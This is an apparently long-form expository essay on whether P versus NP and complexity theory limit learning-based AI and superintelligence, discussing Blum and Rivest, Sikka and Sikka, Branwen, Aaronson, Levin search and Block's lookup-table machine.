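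The proof reduces from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of dividing items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely in one group. For example, the items might be 1, 2 and 3, and the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each item becomes a negative example, at the corners 100, 010 and 001 of a cube. Each subset becomes a positive example with ones in the places of its members, at 110 and 011, and the origin 000 is also positive. One valid split puts item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other. To match this split, one plane can cut off the corner 010 and a second can cut off 100 and 001, while all the positive corners stay on the origin's side of both planes.

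Conversely, if a plane cuts off 100 and 010 from the origin, it must cut off 110 too, because the weighted sum for 110 equals the sums for 100 and 010 added together. So a plane cannot cut off all the members of a listed subset without misclassifying that subset's positive example, which means any correct placement of the planes gives a correct division of the items. Blum and Rivest add three more inputs and six more examples to stop the output node from separating the points in some other way. A fast and perfect training algorithm for this three-node network would therefore give a fast algorithm for set splitting.

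Companies' success in training networks with billions of weights does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case over all possible sets of examples. Blum and Rivest write that any training algorithm will do badly on some types of training problem as the size grows. The examples in those problems may look like encoded set-splitting problems, unlike photographs or text. The theorem is also about finding a perfect fit or determining that none exists, whereas an engineer can stop at a small error without proving that no better weights exist.

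Tolerating errors cannot be the whole explanation, because Judd's two-thirds version is also NP-complete. The freedom to change the network matters at least as much. The theorem is about finding weights for a network fixed in advance, whereas an engineer can choose a larger network. Blum and Rivest describe a variant, also NP-complete to train, in which the output node computes whether the two hidden nodes disagree. A single node can classify any set of examples that this variant can, provided it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, which turns 100 inputs into 5,050. Linear programming can train that single node in polynomial time.

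Blum and Rivest concluded that finding a suitable network and a suitable encoding of the input is important, which is close to what Guerzhoy says about inductive bias. Neither their work nor Guerzhoy's proves that suitable networks exist for every task that matters. The success of large networks is evidence about the tasks engineers have tried, and a sceptic can still hold that some part of human ability is different. But the sceptic would need to support this with an argument about that ability, not just the NP-completeness of training in general.

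### A fixed amount of work per token

A trained language model might face another limit when it runs. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the computation per token does not depend on how hard the question is. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) measured this on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It performed exactly 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. They take the number of operations to be of order N²·d, where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

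Their theorem is that a model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is the size of the task and is smaller than N. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Some problems solvable in n³ steps, for instance, are not solvable in n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, so the limit would remain even if P equalled NP. It would apply to ordinary polynomial tasks.

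The argument is sound for a single token. If a question needs more steps than the model performs before it outputs the answer, the model cannot have worked the answer out. It may still be right by recall or luck, but Sikka and Sikka count those correct answers as hallucinations too. Their examples are less well supported. The hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need more time, but it does not show that any particular problem does. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ steps by the schoolbook method, but mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. Sikka and Sikka also say that a model cannot correctly work out how many strings of k tokens a vocabulary of n tokens allows, but the answer is nᵏ, which takes only a few multiplications to compute.

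The main objection is that a model's answer usually has more than one token. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The small Llama model performs about 6.4 billion operations for each token, so a 10,000-token chain of thought would add about 64 trillion operations, and the model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as a person uses scrap paper.

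Sikka and Sikka reply that a reasoning model still uses the same basic operation, and that a single step may need more calculation than that operation can perform. But a computer's processor also does only a small, fixed amount of work in each cycle, and it runs n³ algorithms by repeating the cycle. If one step is too large, it can usually be split into smaller ones. They also argue that the number of tokens available for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. This limit is real, especially for tasks that take exponential time, but it depends on how much computing a user can afford, not on a fixed power of N.

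As evidence of such a limit, they cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models collapsed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With m disks, the shortest solution has 2ᵐ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty. The solution is long, but finding the next move is easy, and no solver could write out a million moves in fewer than a million steps. Small errors may also matter more than complexity. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would get all 1,023 right only about 36 percent of the time.

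External tools weaken the argument further. A short program can print the solution for any number of disks, so a model that can write and run one does not have to produce the moves itself. The total computation then includes the work done by the computer running the program. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may overcome the limits of a single model, and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Their theorem therefore applies only to agents that do all their computing inside the model and generate too few tokens for the task.

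They also doubt that one AI agent can check another's work. To verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they write, an agent that uses no bounds or other shortcuts would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ others. Nobody works under that restriction, and the proof for the tour of Sweden used bounds to rule out vast numbers of routes at once. To check only that one route is shorter than another, an agent just has to add up the distances.

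### What a sound proof would have to show

A proof that learning cannot produce human-level AI would first need a mathematical definition of the behaviour to be learned, which is difficult because nobody has a formula for what people do. Guerzhoy suggests that researchers might instead check part of the link between a hard problem and human behaviour empirically. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. This sceptical argument does not rely on complexity classes, so P versus NP has no bearing on it.

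Given a definition, the sceptic would have to show that the hard cases occur in human behaviour itself, by translating a known hard problem into situations that people actually face and responses that they actually give. The sceptic would also have to show that these cases matter, because an AI that failed to learn only the outputs of secret ciphers could still do everything else a person does.

The proof would then have to cover the inductive biases that engineers could build in, including any they copy from the brain. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, so a proof that no learner can do this must be wrong somewhere. The natural reply is that children inherit the right biases from evolution, and Rich and colleagues would say that evolution did the hard search. But then the search has already succeeded once, and the sceptic would need to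 explain why engineers could not reuse its result or reach it another way.

Even a proof that met all these conditions would be about whether a system behaves like a person, whereas superintelligence depends on how well it performs. In the AI-by-Learning problem, a chess move that no person would make counts as a failure even if it wins the game. To rule out superintelligence through learning, a proof would have to show that no feasible training could reach a specified standard of performance.

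## The claim that the answer would change little

Some writers think the answer would change little because Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing a machine with people, and P versus NP involves no such comparison. Aaronson (2017) points out in his survey *P ?= NP* that P ≠ NP would limit every classical digital computer, and plausibly the human brain as well. He therefore remarks that robots could take over with heuristics that were merely better than ours. A proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one. A fast algorithm would automate only the creative work whose results a program can quickly check, and it is unclear how well any program could recognise a great symphony.

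In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP means computers can never replace human mathematicians. He thinks P ≠ NP suggests only that robots, once they overtake people, will also lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. On this account, P ≠ NP affects what a superintelligence could do, but not whether one could exist.

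Walsh replies that heuristics have limits too, and some theorems support him. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reports that no efficient heuristic can be right on almost all instances of an NP-hard problem unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. But this is a limit on any solver's success rate, and nobody has shown that human heuristics are close to it.

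The LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Aaronson and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what an AI or a person can do. It argues that a solver may be able to exploit a regularity in a particular instance, accept an approximate answer or avoid the problem.

One reader objected that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, whose number explodes. The author replied that people would face the same explosion if they designed engines or computer processors by trying one design after another, yet they have designed both. The author calls this weak evidence, which seems right. It shows that some enormous search spaces have structure that designers can use, but finished engines and processors are a biased sample because they leave out the projects that engineers abandoned.

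### What more computing power buys

Branwen gives the most detailed version of the deflationary position, in a set of replies to the eight-step argument. Two of them address the third step, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the rest. First, agents can run the same algorithm at very different speeds. Complexity theory ignores such constant factors, but careful programming and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster. Second, a powerful agent can acquire more hardware. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions companies with millions of processor cores and considers thousandfold or millionfold increases.

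Both replies amount to multiplying the number of steps an agent can perform in a given time by some factor M. If a task of size n takes nᵏ steps, the largest n the agent can handle is multiplied by M^(1/k). If the task takes cⁿ steps, the largest n increases by log M / log c, however large it was before. The table compares 10¹⁵ steps, which take about twelve days at a billion steps per second, with a million times as many.

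| Cost of the task | Largest n at first | Largest n with a million times more computing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 69 | 20 more |
| 1.5ⁿ | 85 | 119 | 34 more |
| 1.1ⁿ | 362 | 507 | 145 more |
| n³ | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 times |
| n² | about 32 million | about 32 billion | 1,000 times |

Branwen writes that if an agent can handle inputs two or ten times as large, the difference is hard to dismiss as slight. On a task that costs n² steps, doubling the input size n takes four times the computing power. On a task that costs 2ⁿ steps, going from n = 49 to n = 98 takes more than 500 trillion times as much. Branwen also suggests that a human-level AI limited to "a few dozen doublings" would still be formidable. If these are doublings of hardware, 36 of them add 36 to n on a 2ⁿ task. If they are doublings of n, each one squares the number of steps, and three of them take a task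 from n = 50 to n = 400, or about 10¹²⁰ steps. So neither faster programs nor more hardware can give an agent a large lead in problem size on a task that really costs 2ⁿ steps.

More hardware still helps in other ways. The gain is large on tasks that take polynomial time. Even on exponential tasks, an agent with a million times the computing power could solve a million separate problems of size 49 while its rival solved one. Branwen also points out that producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training, whereas AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, can be copied to another computer. Software copies of human brains would face the same complexity limits as the originals, but Branwen expects that billions of them running on cheap hardware would transform society.

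A constant factor can also represent knowledge, and then it may be far larger than a million. In *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures*, Levin, the co-discoverer of NP-completeness, asks how people solve problems on which known algorithms fail. He notes that where solutions are easy to check, theorists already have a search method that is optimal up to a constant factor. Roughly, it runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more of the time, and checks their outputs. Suppose an expert's method fits into a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. The search gives that program one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of its time, so it may take about 10³⁰¹ times as long as the expert. Under Levin's criterion, the expert's method and the blind search are equally good because they differ only by a constant factor.

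This supports the deflationary position better than faster chips do. By the formula above, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds 1,000 to n on a 2ⁿ task, compared with 20 for a million times more hardware. But human experts don't search blindly, and nobody knows how much a method could improve on theirs.

### Changing the problem and winning by a little

Branwen also argues that an agent can often change the problem. A self-driving car may see less well than a human driver, but engineers can give it lidar, which measures distances with a laser. A warehouse robot may navigate badly until somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Exponential growth does not weaken this argument, because the agent no longer has to do the exponential task. But an agent can't always change the problem. A mathematician who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true cannot substitute an easier one, and a code-breaker has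 to attack the cipher the other side chose.

The fourth step of the argument is that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward. Branwen replies that small advantages often have large effects, especially in competition, where an athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second. A similar effect appears in businesses with thin margins. Suppose a shipping company has revenue of 100 million dollars and costs of 97 million. If better planning cuts its costs by one percent, its profit rises by almost a third.

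Branwen's chess example shows how such advantages add up. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent against Carlsen in a single game. If draws are ignored, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Komodo has this advantage even though both players face the same rapid growth in possible moves and neither can search the game to the end.

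This reply also holds under exponential growth, because the reward depends on who does better, not on the size of n. It is weaker where there is no competition. A laboratory that can simulate a molecule with 69 particles instead of 49 may learn only a little more chemistry, in which case the fourth step could be correct.

The fifth step holds that slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. Branwen argues against it by appealing to compound growth. The strength of this objection depends on the number of rounds of growth. An investor who earns 6 percent a year instead of 5 has about 60 percent more after 50 years, but would have about 114 times as much after 500. An AI might go through these rounds faster than a person, though complexity theory does not determine how fast.

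Branwen concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. Anyone who wants to derive a limit on AI from computing resources would have to connect an algorithm's performance to ability on a range of actual tasks, and then connect that ability to economic or military results.

### How much a complexity class reveals

A LessWrong post recommending Branwen's essay first claimed that knowing a problem's complexity class provides approximately zero evidence about whether an AI could solve it. A reader objected that this was much too strong. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps, which is good evidence that sorting is easy. There is also good evidence that simulating quantum systems in general on an ordinary computer is hard, because every known method takes exponential time. The reader granted that there are many exceptions but maintained that complexity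 is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when the result concerns average cases and approximate answers. The post's author then withdrew the strong claim and defended a weaker one.

Aaronson's survey supports the objection. He reports that most of the problems in P that computer scientists care about take linear, quadratic or cubic time, while most of those outside P take cⁿ steps by any known algorithm, with c well above 1. In the table, n is multiplied by 100 or more for the first group but grows by only a few dozen for the second. An engineer who knows a task's complexity class can therefore often predict whether more hardware will help. Another reader gave Bayesian networks as an example. These represent how the probabilities of many events depend on one another. Exact inference in them is NP-hard, so nobody should expect to reach general intelligence by applying a naive method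 to ever larger networks.

It is much harder to predict from a problem's complexity class which of two agents will do better at it. Magnus Carlsen and the chess engine Komodo play the same game, so its complexity class can't explain the difference in their ratings.

### The argument from human minds

Some writers use human beings as a counterexample to impossibility claims. People have general intelligence even though, as far as anyone knows, NP-complete problems are hard, so the hardness of these problems does not rule out general intelligence. Extending the argument to machines requires the premise that a computer could do what a brain does. Aaronson accepts this premise and sees no reason why a computer could not simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary. The argument holds whichever way P versus NP turns out. If P equals NP, there is no barrier of this kind, and if it does not,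 people are intelligent without a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems.

*10 quick takes about AGI* uses the same reasoning to estimate how hard it is to find the algorithms behind intelligence. It argues that they cannot be too complicated, because evolution found them by mutation and fitted them into a brain. Commenters replied that evolution had vast physical resources, and that its success proves only that finding them is possible. The author guessed that repeating the search might take supercomputers the size of a planet or even a solar system, running for a few years. Even if this guess is right, it gives engineers little reason for optimism unless they can find a shorter way than evolution did.

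The argument also can show at most that human-level intelligence is possible, because it infers what is possible from a known example, and nobody has observed an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A sceptic can accept every premise and still believe that no feasible system could be much better than the human brain.

Going further requires another premise, and the most modest is about speed. The computation needed to run a mind grows in proportion to how long it thinks. If a computer could run a human-level mind, a computer a hundred times as fast could give it a century of thinking in a year. This would require faster processors, not just more of them, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones. The faster mind would still gain little on tasks whose computing time grows exponentially with their size.

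Another possible premise is that brains have room to improve. Branwen compares the number of neurons in different animals, from 760 million in a cat to 86 billion in a human. Each additional neuron seems to bring less benefit than the one before, but the increase still enabled people to remake the planet. This suggests that further improvement is possible, though elephants have about 267 billion neurons and have not overtaken people, which Branwen attributes to the size of their bodies. Chess and Go programs are more direct evidence that performance can exceed the human level, but only in those games.

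### The benefits without the algorithm

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a different reason to think the answer would change little. In 2022 he wrote that computing was heading towards "Optiland", a world with the benefits of P = NP but with codes still unbroken. He argues that machine learning and optimisation software can provide much of what a fast algorithm for NP would. Training a neural network often finds a program that works well, though not the smallest one that fits the data, which such an algorithm could find. Optimisation software solves many large routing and scheduling problems exactly. Ciphers are harder to break with these methods because their designers deliberately choose hard problems, whereas the problems that arise in nature or business are often easier.

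In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow distinguishes the formal conjecture from the intuitive idea that whatever is easy to check is easy to find. He writes that AI has brought people most of the good consequences of the intuitive idea, but that he does not expect to see a proof that settles the formal conjecture in his lifetime.

Fortnow made a stronger statement that November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). He thinks examples of real-world problems that still need P = NP are running out, and asks what anyone could do with it, apart from breaking codes, that they could not do by other means. In 2022, he had said his dream was for an AI system to take one of his informal proofs, fill in the details and verify it. He now admits that he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in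 less than five years. He also cites a computer-generated formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the same Clay list as P versus NP.

He also expects that no version of the 3-SAT algorithm announced in October 2026 will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical SAT solvers. If he is right, a major theoretical discovery will have made little difference in practice. That would not show what a practical polynomial-time algorithm would do, because the new algorithm is neither practical nor polynomial-time.

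Aaronson's survey, written nine years earlier, contains an answer to Fortnow's question. He argues that practical experience is misleading because people don't attempt searches they believe to be hopeless. Nobody uses brute force to search all formal proofs of up to a billion lines for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody searches all ten-megabyte programs for one that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time, because there are about 2^80,000,000 of them. With a practical algorithm for NP, people could seriously consider both searches.

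The mathematical results of 2026 also leave much for such an algorithm to do. Gasarch notes on the blog Computational Complexity that OpenAI reports its model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and produced results, some of them partial, for 372 families of problems. For each statement that remained open, a practical algorithm for NP could find a formal proof up to a chosen length or establish that no proof that short exists. When a current AI system fails to find a proof, mathematicians cannot tell whether a short one exists.

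## The claim that a fast algorithm for NP would produce superintelligence

The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 missed some proofs. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) described a machine that would find every proof up to a chosen length. Given a logical formula F and a number n, it determines whether F has a proof n symbols long. Such a machine is easy to design, because it can check every string of n symbols. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine on its hardest formula. If the number were a constant times n, or even n², he wrote, machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from formulating the axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

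Gödel thought such slow growth "entirely possible". The only lower limit he could derive was a constant times n, and he knew of comparable speedups elsewhere in mathematics. If trial and error must check N candidates, his machine would take about log N or (log N)² steps. For proofs written as 1,000 zeros and ones, N is about 10³⁰¹, log N (in base 2) is 1,000, and its square is a million. He wondered whether a similar speedup was possible in testing whether a number is prime. It is, and *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (Aaronson, 2008) recounts that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test that is always right. Nobody has found anything comparable for proofs.

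In his 2017 survey, Aaronson adds that anyone with a practical algorithm for NP could program a computer to look for proofs of the other Clay problems. He assumes those proofs have no more than about 10¹² symbols. But even a machine that proved every theorem with a proof within that length would be superhuman only in mathematics. The claim that a fast algorithm for NP would lead to superintelligence depends on a further argument, which treats learning as a search.

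### Learning by finding the smallest circuit

A circuit, in this argument, is a network of gates that combine bits by "and", "or" and "not". Suppose someone has a large set of examples, each of which pairs a string of bits, such as a photograph, with a one-bit answer, such as whether it shows a cat. With a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, a computer could learn from them in five steps:

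1. Ask whether some circuit with at most s gates gives the right answer on every example. This question is in NP, because the circuit is the certificate and a program can check it by running it on the examples.
2. Translate the question into a 3-SAT formula and use the fast algorithm to answer it.
3. Repeat with other values of s, halving the range each time. About 20 questions are enough to find the smallest size up to a million gates.
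4. Recover the circuit itself one bit at a time, with further yes-or-no questions.
5. Run the circuit on new inputs and treat its outputs as predictions.

Real data contain mistakes, and a circuit that reproduced them all would be needlessly large. One could instead ask for a circuit that is right on 95 percent of the examples, which is just as easy to check. The method also works for other predictors. Aaronson suggests looking for the neural-network settings that best predict past stock prices, or the shortest program that prints the complete works of Shakespeare in at most 100 million operations.

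A circuit that fits the examples may still be useless for anything else, since a large enough circuit can simply store the answers. Small size helps because there are few small circuits, so it is unlikely that a bad one would fit a lot of data by luck. Aaronson gives the calculation in his 2011 essay on philosophy. Call a circuit bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. If the m examples are independent random draws, a particular bad circuit has a chance below (1 − ε)ᵐ of getting them all right. If every circuit under consideration has a description of b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ circuits. The chance that any bad one fits all the data is therefore at most 2ᵇ(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

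m ≥ (1/ε) × (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

For circuits with descriptions of 10,000 bits, an error rate of 1 percent and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, about 695,000 examples are enough. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a trillion takes only about 1,400 more. But a description of 700,000 bits could store the answers to all of those examples, and for circuits of that size the formula requires about 48.5 million examples.

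The calculation shows that a small circuit that fits the data will probably predict well, but it does not show how to find one. Aaronson notes that for some natural learning problems, any fast method would also break widely used ciphers. A practical algorithm for NP would remove this obstacle, which is the main reason to think it would do much more for AI than prove theorems.

### Where a small circuit can mislead

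The guarantee covers new inputs only if they come from the same source as the examples. Aaronson considers this the theory's most serious drawback. The theory describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not an Einstein who makes predictions about new kinds of phenomena. Scientists want explanations that hold in circumstances nobody has observed, and Aaronson regards finding a convincing mathematical model of that kind of learning as an open problem. With stock prices, for example, the settings that best fit the past might beat the market in future, but he thinks they are a reasonable bet only if nobody else knows them.

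Searching for small circuits can also miss patterns that have a short description but take billions of steps to work out. A circuit uses each gate once per input, so a small circuit cannot carry out a long calculation. For example, a picture might come from applying one simple formula over and over at every point. The smallest circuit that fits a sample of such a picture may be little better than a list of the sampled points. Searching for short programs avoids this problem if the programs have enough time to run.

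Aaronson says the shortest program for Shakespeare's works might merely be a clever kind of text compression, but that if a program that began by simulating Shakespeare's brain were shorter, the search would find that instead. The search could not find such a program under his limit of 100 million operations. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, so the program would run out of time before updating each of them once. Raising the limit would make the search require more computation. A simulation is also unlikely to be the shorter program, because the complete works have about five million characters, or 40 million bits, while storing even one bit for each connection would take 10¹⁴ bits.

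Raising the limit helps only if the algorithm is extremely fast. A program that updates every connection once a second performs about 10¹⁹ operations per simulated day, and the formula describing its run must be at least that long. Gödel mentioned algorithms that take n steps and n² steps together. For this formula, an n² algorithm would need 10³⁸ steps, which would take about three trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers. At the same speed, an algorithm that takes n steps would finish in ten seconds.

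Aaronson gives a more plausible version of the idea in the 2017 survey. He suggests that a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia might need to encode many of the principles of human intelligence. General principles could be far more compact than any one person's brain. Still, nobody has shown that the best compression of a text must contain these principles, or that a program with them could use them for anything except printing that text.

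### The algorithm that already exists on paper

If P equals NP, Levin's universal search already finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The search divides its time among programs, giving a program of L bits about one part in 2^L. For 3-SAT, it ends when some program outputs a setting that satisfies the formula.

If P equals NP, some program finds a solution, whenever there is one, in at most c·nᵏ steps for some fixed c and k. The search ends once that program finishes and its answer is checked, if not earlier, so it takes at most about 2^L × c·nᵏ steps plus the time for checking. The program's length, L, doesn't depend on the formula, so 2^L is a constant and the total is still polynomial. Nobody has to know which program it is, or even that P equals NP. If the formula has no solution, however, the search runs forever.

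The constant is so large that the method is useless. The table assumes the successful program would take only a thousandth of a second if it ran alone.

| Length of the successful program | Factor 2^L | Time for universal search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 50 bits | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 1,000 bits | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹⁰ years |

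Practical SAT solvers are many times longer than 1,000 bits. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs. For a formula with a few hundred variables, trying every setting would be far quicker than waiting for a 1,000-bit program's turn to run.

The claim therefore has to be about a practical algorithm, because P equaling NP could not by itself produce superintelligence. If P equals NP, it always has, and Levin's method has been available since the 1970s without changing anything.

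### Polynomial time that nobody could use

Even a newly discovered algorithm with no such constant could be useless if it took n¹⁰⁰ steps. On an input of length 1,000, it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps, whereas an algorithm that takes n² steps would need a million, or a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second.

An algorithm that solved formulas with n variables in n¹⁰⁰ steps would be slower than brute force, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, for every n from 2 to 995. It would overtake brute force only at about n = 996, where both take about 10³⁰⁰ steps. No one could therefore use it to solve any formula sooner, even though its discovery would prove that P equals NP and win the Clay prize.

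In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson treats statements about growth rates as shorthand for statements about inputs of realistic size. For example, he proposes that no physical procedure can decide in general, within 10⁸⁰ seconds and with at least a two-thirds chance of being right, whether a network of 10⁸ points contains a clique of 10⁷ points. This could be true even if P equals NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm could take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 10⁸⁰⁰ steps for a network of this size.

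An optimist can reply that faster algorithms would follow the first one. Aaronson notes in his survey that when the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem takes n⁶ or n¹⁰ steps, researchers often lower the exponent later, or find that the algorithm runs much faster in practice than they can prove. This happened with linear programming and primality testing. Even a non-constructive proof would give people a strong reason to look for the algorithm. These are good reasons not to dismiss an impractical proof, but going from n¹⁰⁰ to n³ is a much larger improvement than going from n¹⁰ to n³, and no theorem guarantees that either is possible.

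### What a practical algorithm would not supply

A scientist with an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in a small multiple of n steps would still need data. Two small circuits might both fit every observation so far but disagree about an untried drug. Because a program can easily check whether the circuits disagree on a given case, the algorithm could find such a case and so help choose the next experiment. But somebody would still have to carry out the experiment, and the algorithm would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Aaronson cites theoretical work that goes beyond learning from a fixed set of examples by letting learners choose their own experiments, but the results of those experiments still come from outside the learner.

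A search also needs a program that recognises success, and it is easy to write one that tests for the wrong thing. One of Aaronson's examples of a task for a fast algorithm is writing a program that does brilliantly on the standard American college entrance exam. Suppose the test is a past paper with 100 questions and four options for each. The answer key takes only 200 bits, so the smallest program with a perfect score would probably just print the key. Finding a program that reasons would require so many papers that their answers took up more space than a program that could work them out. Even then, the search might return a program that exploited a marking error.

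A computer might be able to learn a test that nobody can write. Aaronson suggests that a practical algorithm could help train a neural network on the artistic preferences of hundreds of experts. A computer could then search for new symphonies that the network rates highly. Learning theory gives a reason to doubt that this would work, because its guarantee covers works from the same source as those the experts judged. The search would instead look for the highest-rated of all possible symphonies, which might be unlike anything the experts had heard.

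### Questions outside NP

Some questions appear to lie outside NP because nobody knows of short certificates for their yes answers. One is whether, for a given circuit, there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output for every input. The polynomial hierarchy consists of questions that can be written as a fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions like these, followed by a fast check.

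If P equals NP, all of these questions are in P. The "for every" part can be settled in polynomial time, because searching for an input on which the two circuits differ is a problem in NP. The remaining question, whether some smaller circuit passes this test, is then also in NP and can be answered in polynomial time. Repeating the step removes any fixed number of alternations.

The number of steps rises quickly with each alternation unless the algorithm is close to linear. With an n² algorithm, the inner test takes about n² steps, so the formula for the whole question is about n² long, and solving it takes about n⁴ steps. Another alternation raises this to n⁸, and one more to n¹⁶. For n = 1,000, these are 10¹², 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸ steps.

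Aaronson's survey cites Larry Stockmeyer's theorem that if P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of solutions to an NP problem to within a very small percentage. Nobody has shown that P = NP would also give a fast way to count them exactly.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, if the rules limit the game to a polynomial number of moves. A certificate that White wins would apparently have to give White's reply to every line of play by Black. The number of alternations between White's and Black's moves grows with the length of the game, so removing them one at a time no longer gives a polynomial-time method. P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE.

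If games can last exponentially many moves, n-by-n chess is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

| Question | Where it belongs | If P equals NP |
|---|---|---|
| Does this circuit have a smaller equivalent? | Polynomial hierarchy | Polynomial time |
| Roughly how many solutions does this formula have? | Approximate counting | Polynomial time |
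| Exactly how many solutions does it have? | Exact counting | Not known |
| Who wins n-by-n chess with a limit on moves? | PSPACE | Not known |
| Who wins n-by-n chess without a limit? | EXPTIME-complete | Still exponential |

For superintelligence, these remaining problems matter less than the lack of data and tests, because beating people rarely requires a perfect solution. The chess program Komodo outplays Magnus Carlsen without solving chess. With a practical algorithm for NP, a programmer could search for a chess program of a given size that beats every smaller one. A computer can check a game between two programs by playing it, so the search problem has only two alternating quantifiers and belongs to the polynomial hierarchy. If such a program exists, the algorithm could find it, although the program might still lose to a perfect player.

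## Whether complexity theory separates human minds from machines

Most of the arguments so far assume that a human brain faces the same computational limits as a machine. Some critics of AI deny this, arguing that a machine could at best imitate thought, or that people can do things no machine can. Older versions of these arguments draw on computability theory, which concerns only whether an algorithm exists. In his 2011 essay on philosophy, Aaronson argues that the debate should be about the time and memory an algorithm needs. One of his main examples is a machine that converses without thinking.

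### A machine with every reply in stock

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Ned Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always responds sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

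Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies comes from its programmers. He was attacking the view that intelligence in conversation is just the capacity to give sensible replies. If he is right, intelligence also depends on how a system produces its replies.

Aaronson instead uses the table to show that computability theory cannot prove that machines must fail the test. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length, with a suitable reply to each, would be too large for the observable universe, but it would be finite, and an algorithm can always look up an entry in a finite table.

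Someone who thinks machines must fail therefore has to claim that any program that passes needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of a proof, since nobody can even prove that P differs from NP. He also mentions a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. Kalai's variant is close to what van Rooij and colleagues claim about machine learning.

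### How large the table would be

Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. His admittedly arbitrary assumptions are that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible hour-long conversations.

A smaller table would hold only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of entries would grow only with the judge's possible remarks. The figures below compare this table with a program limited to n³ characters, where n is the number of characters the judge types, assuming 100 characters per remark.

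| Judge's remarks | n | Longest program allowed | Replies in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million characters | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 200 | 8 million characters | 10³⁰ |
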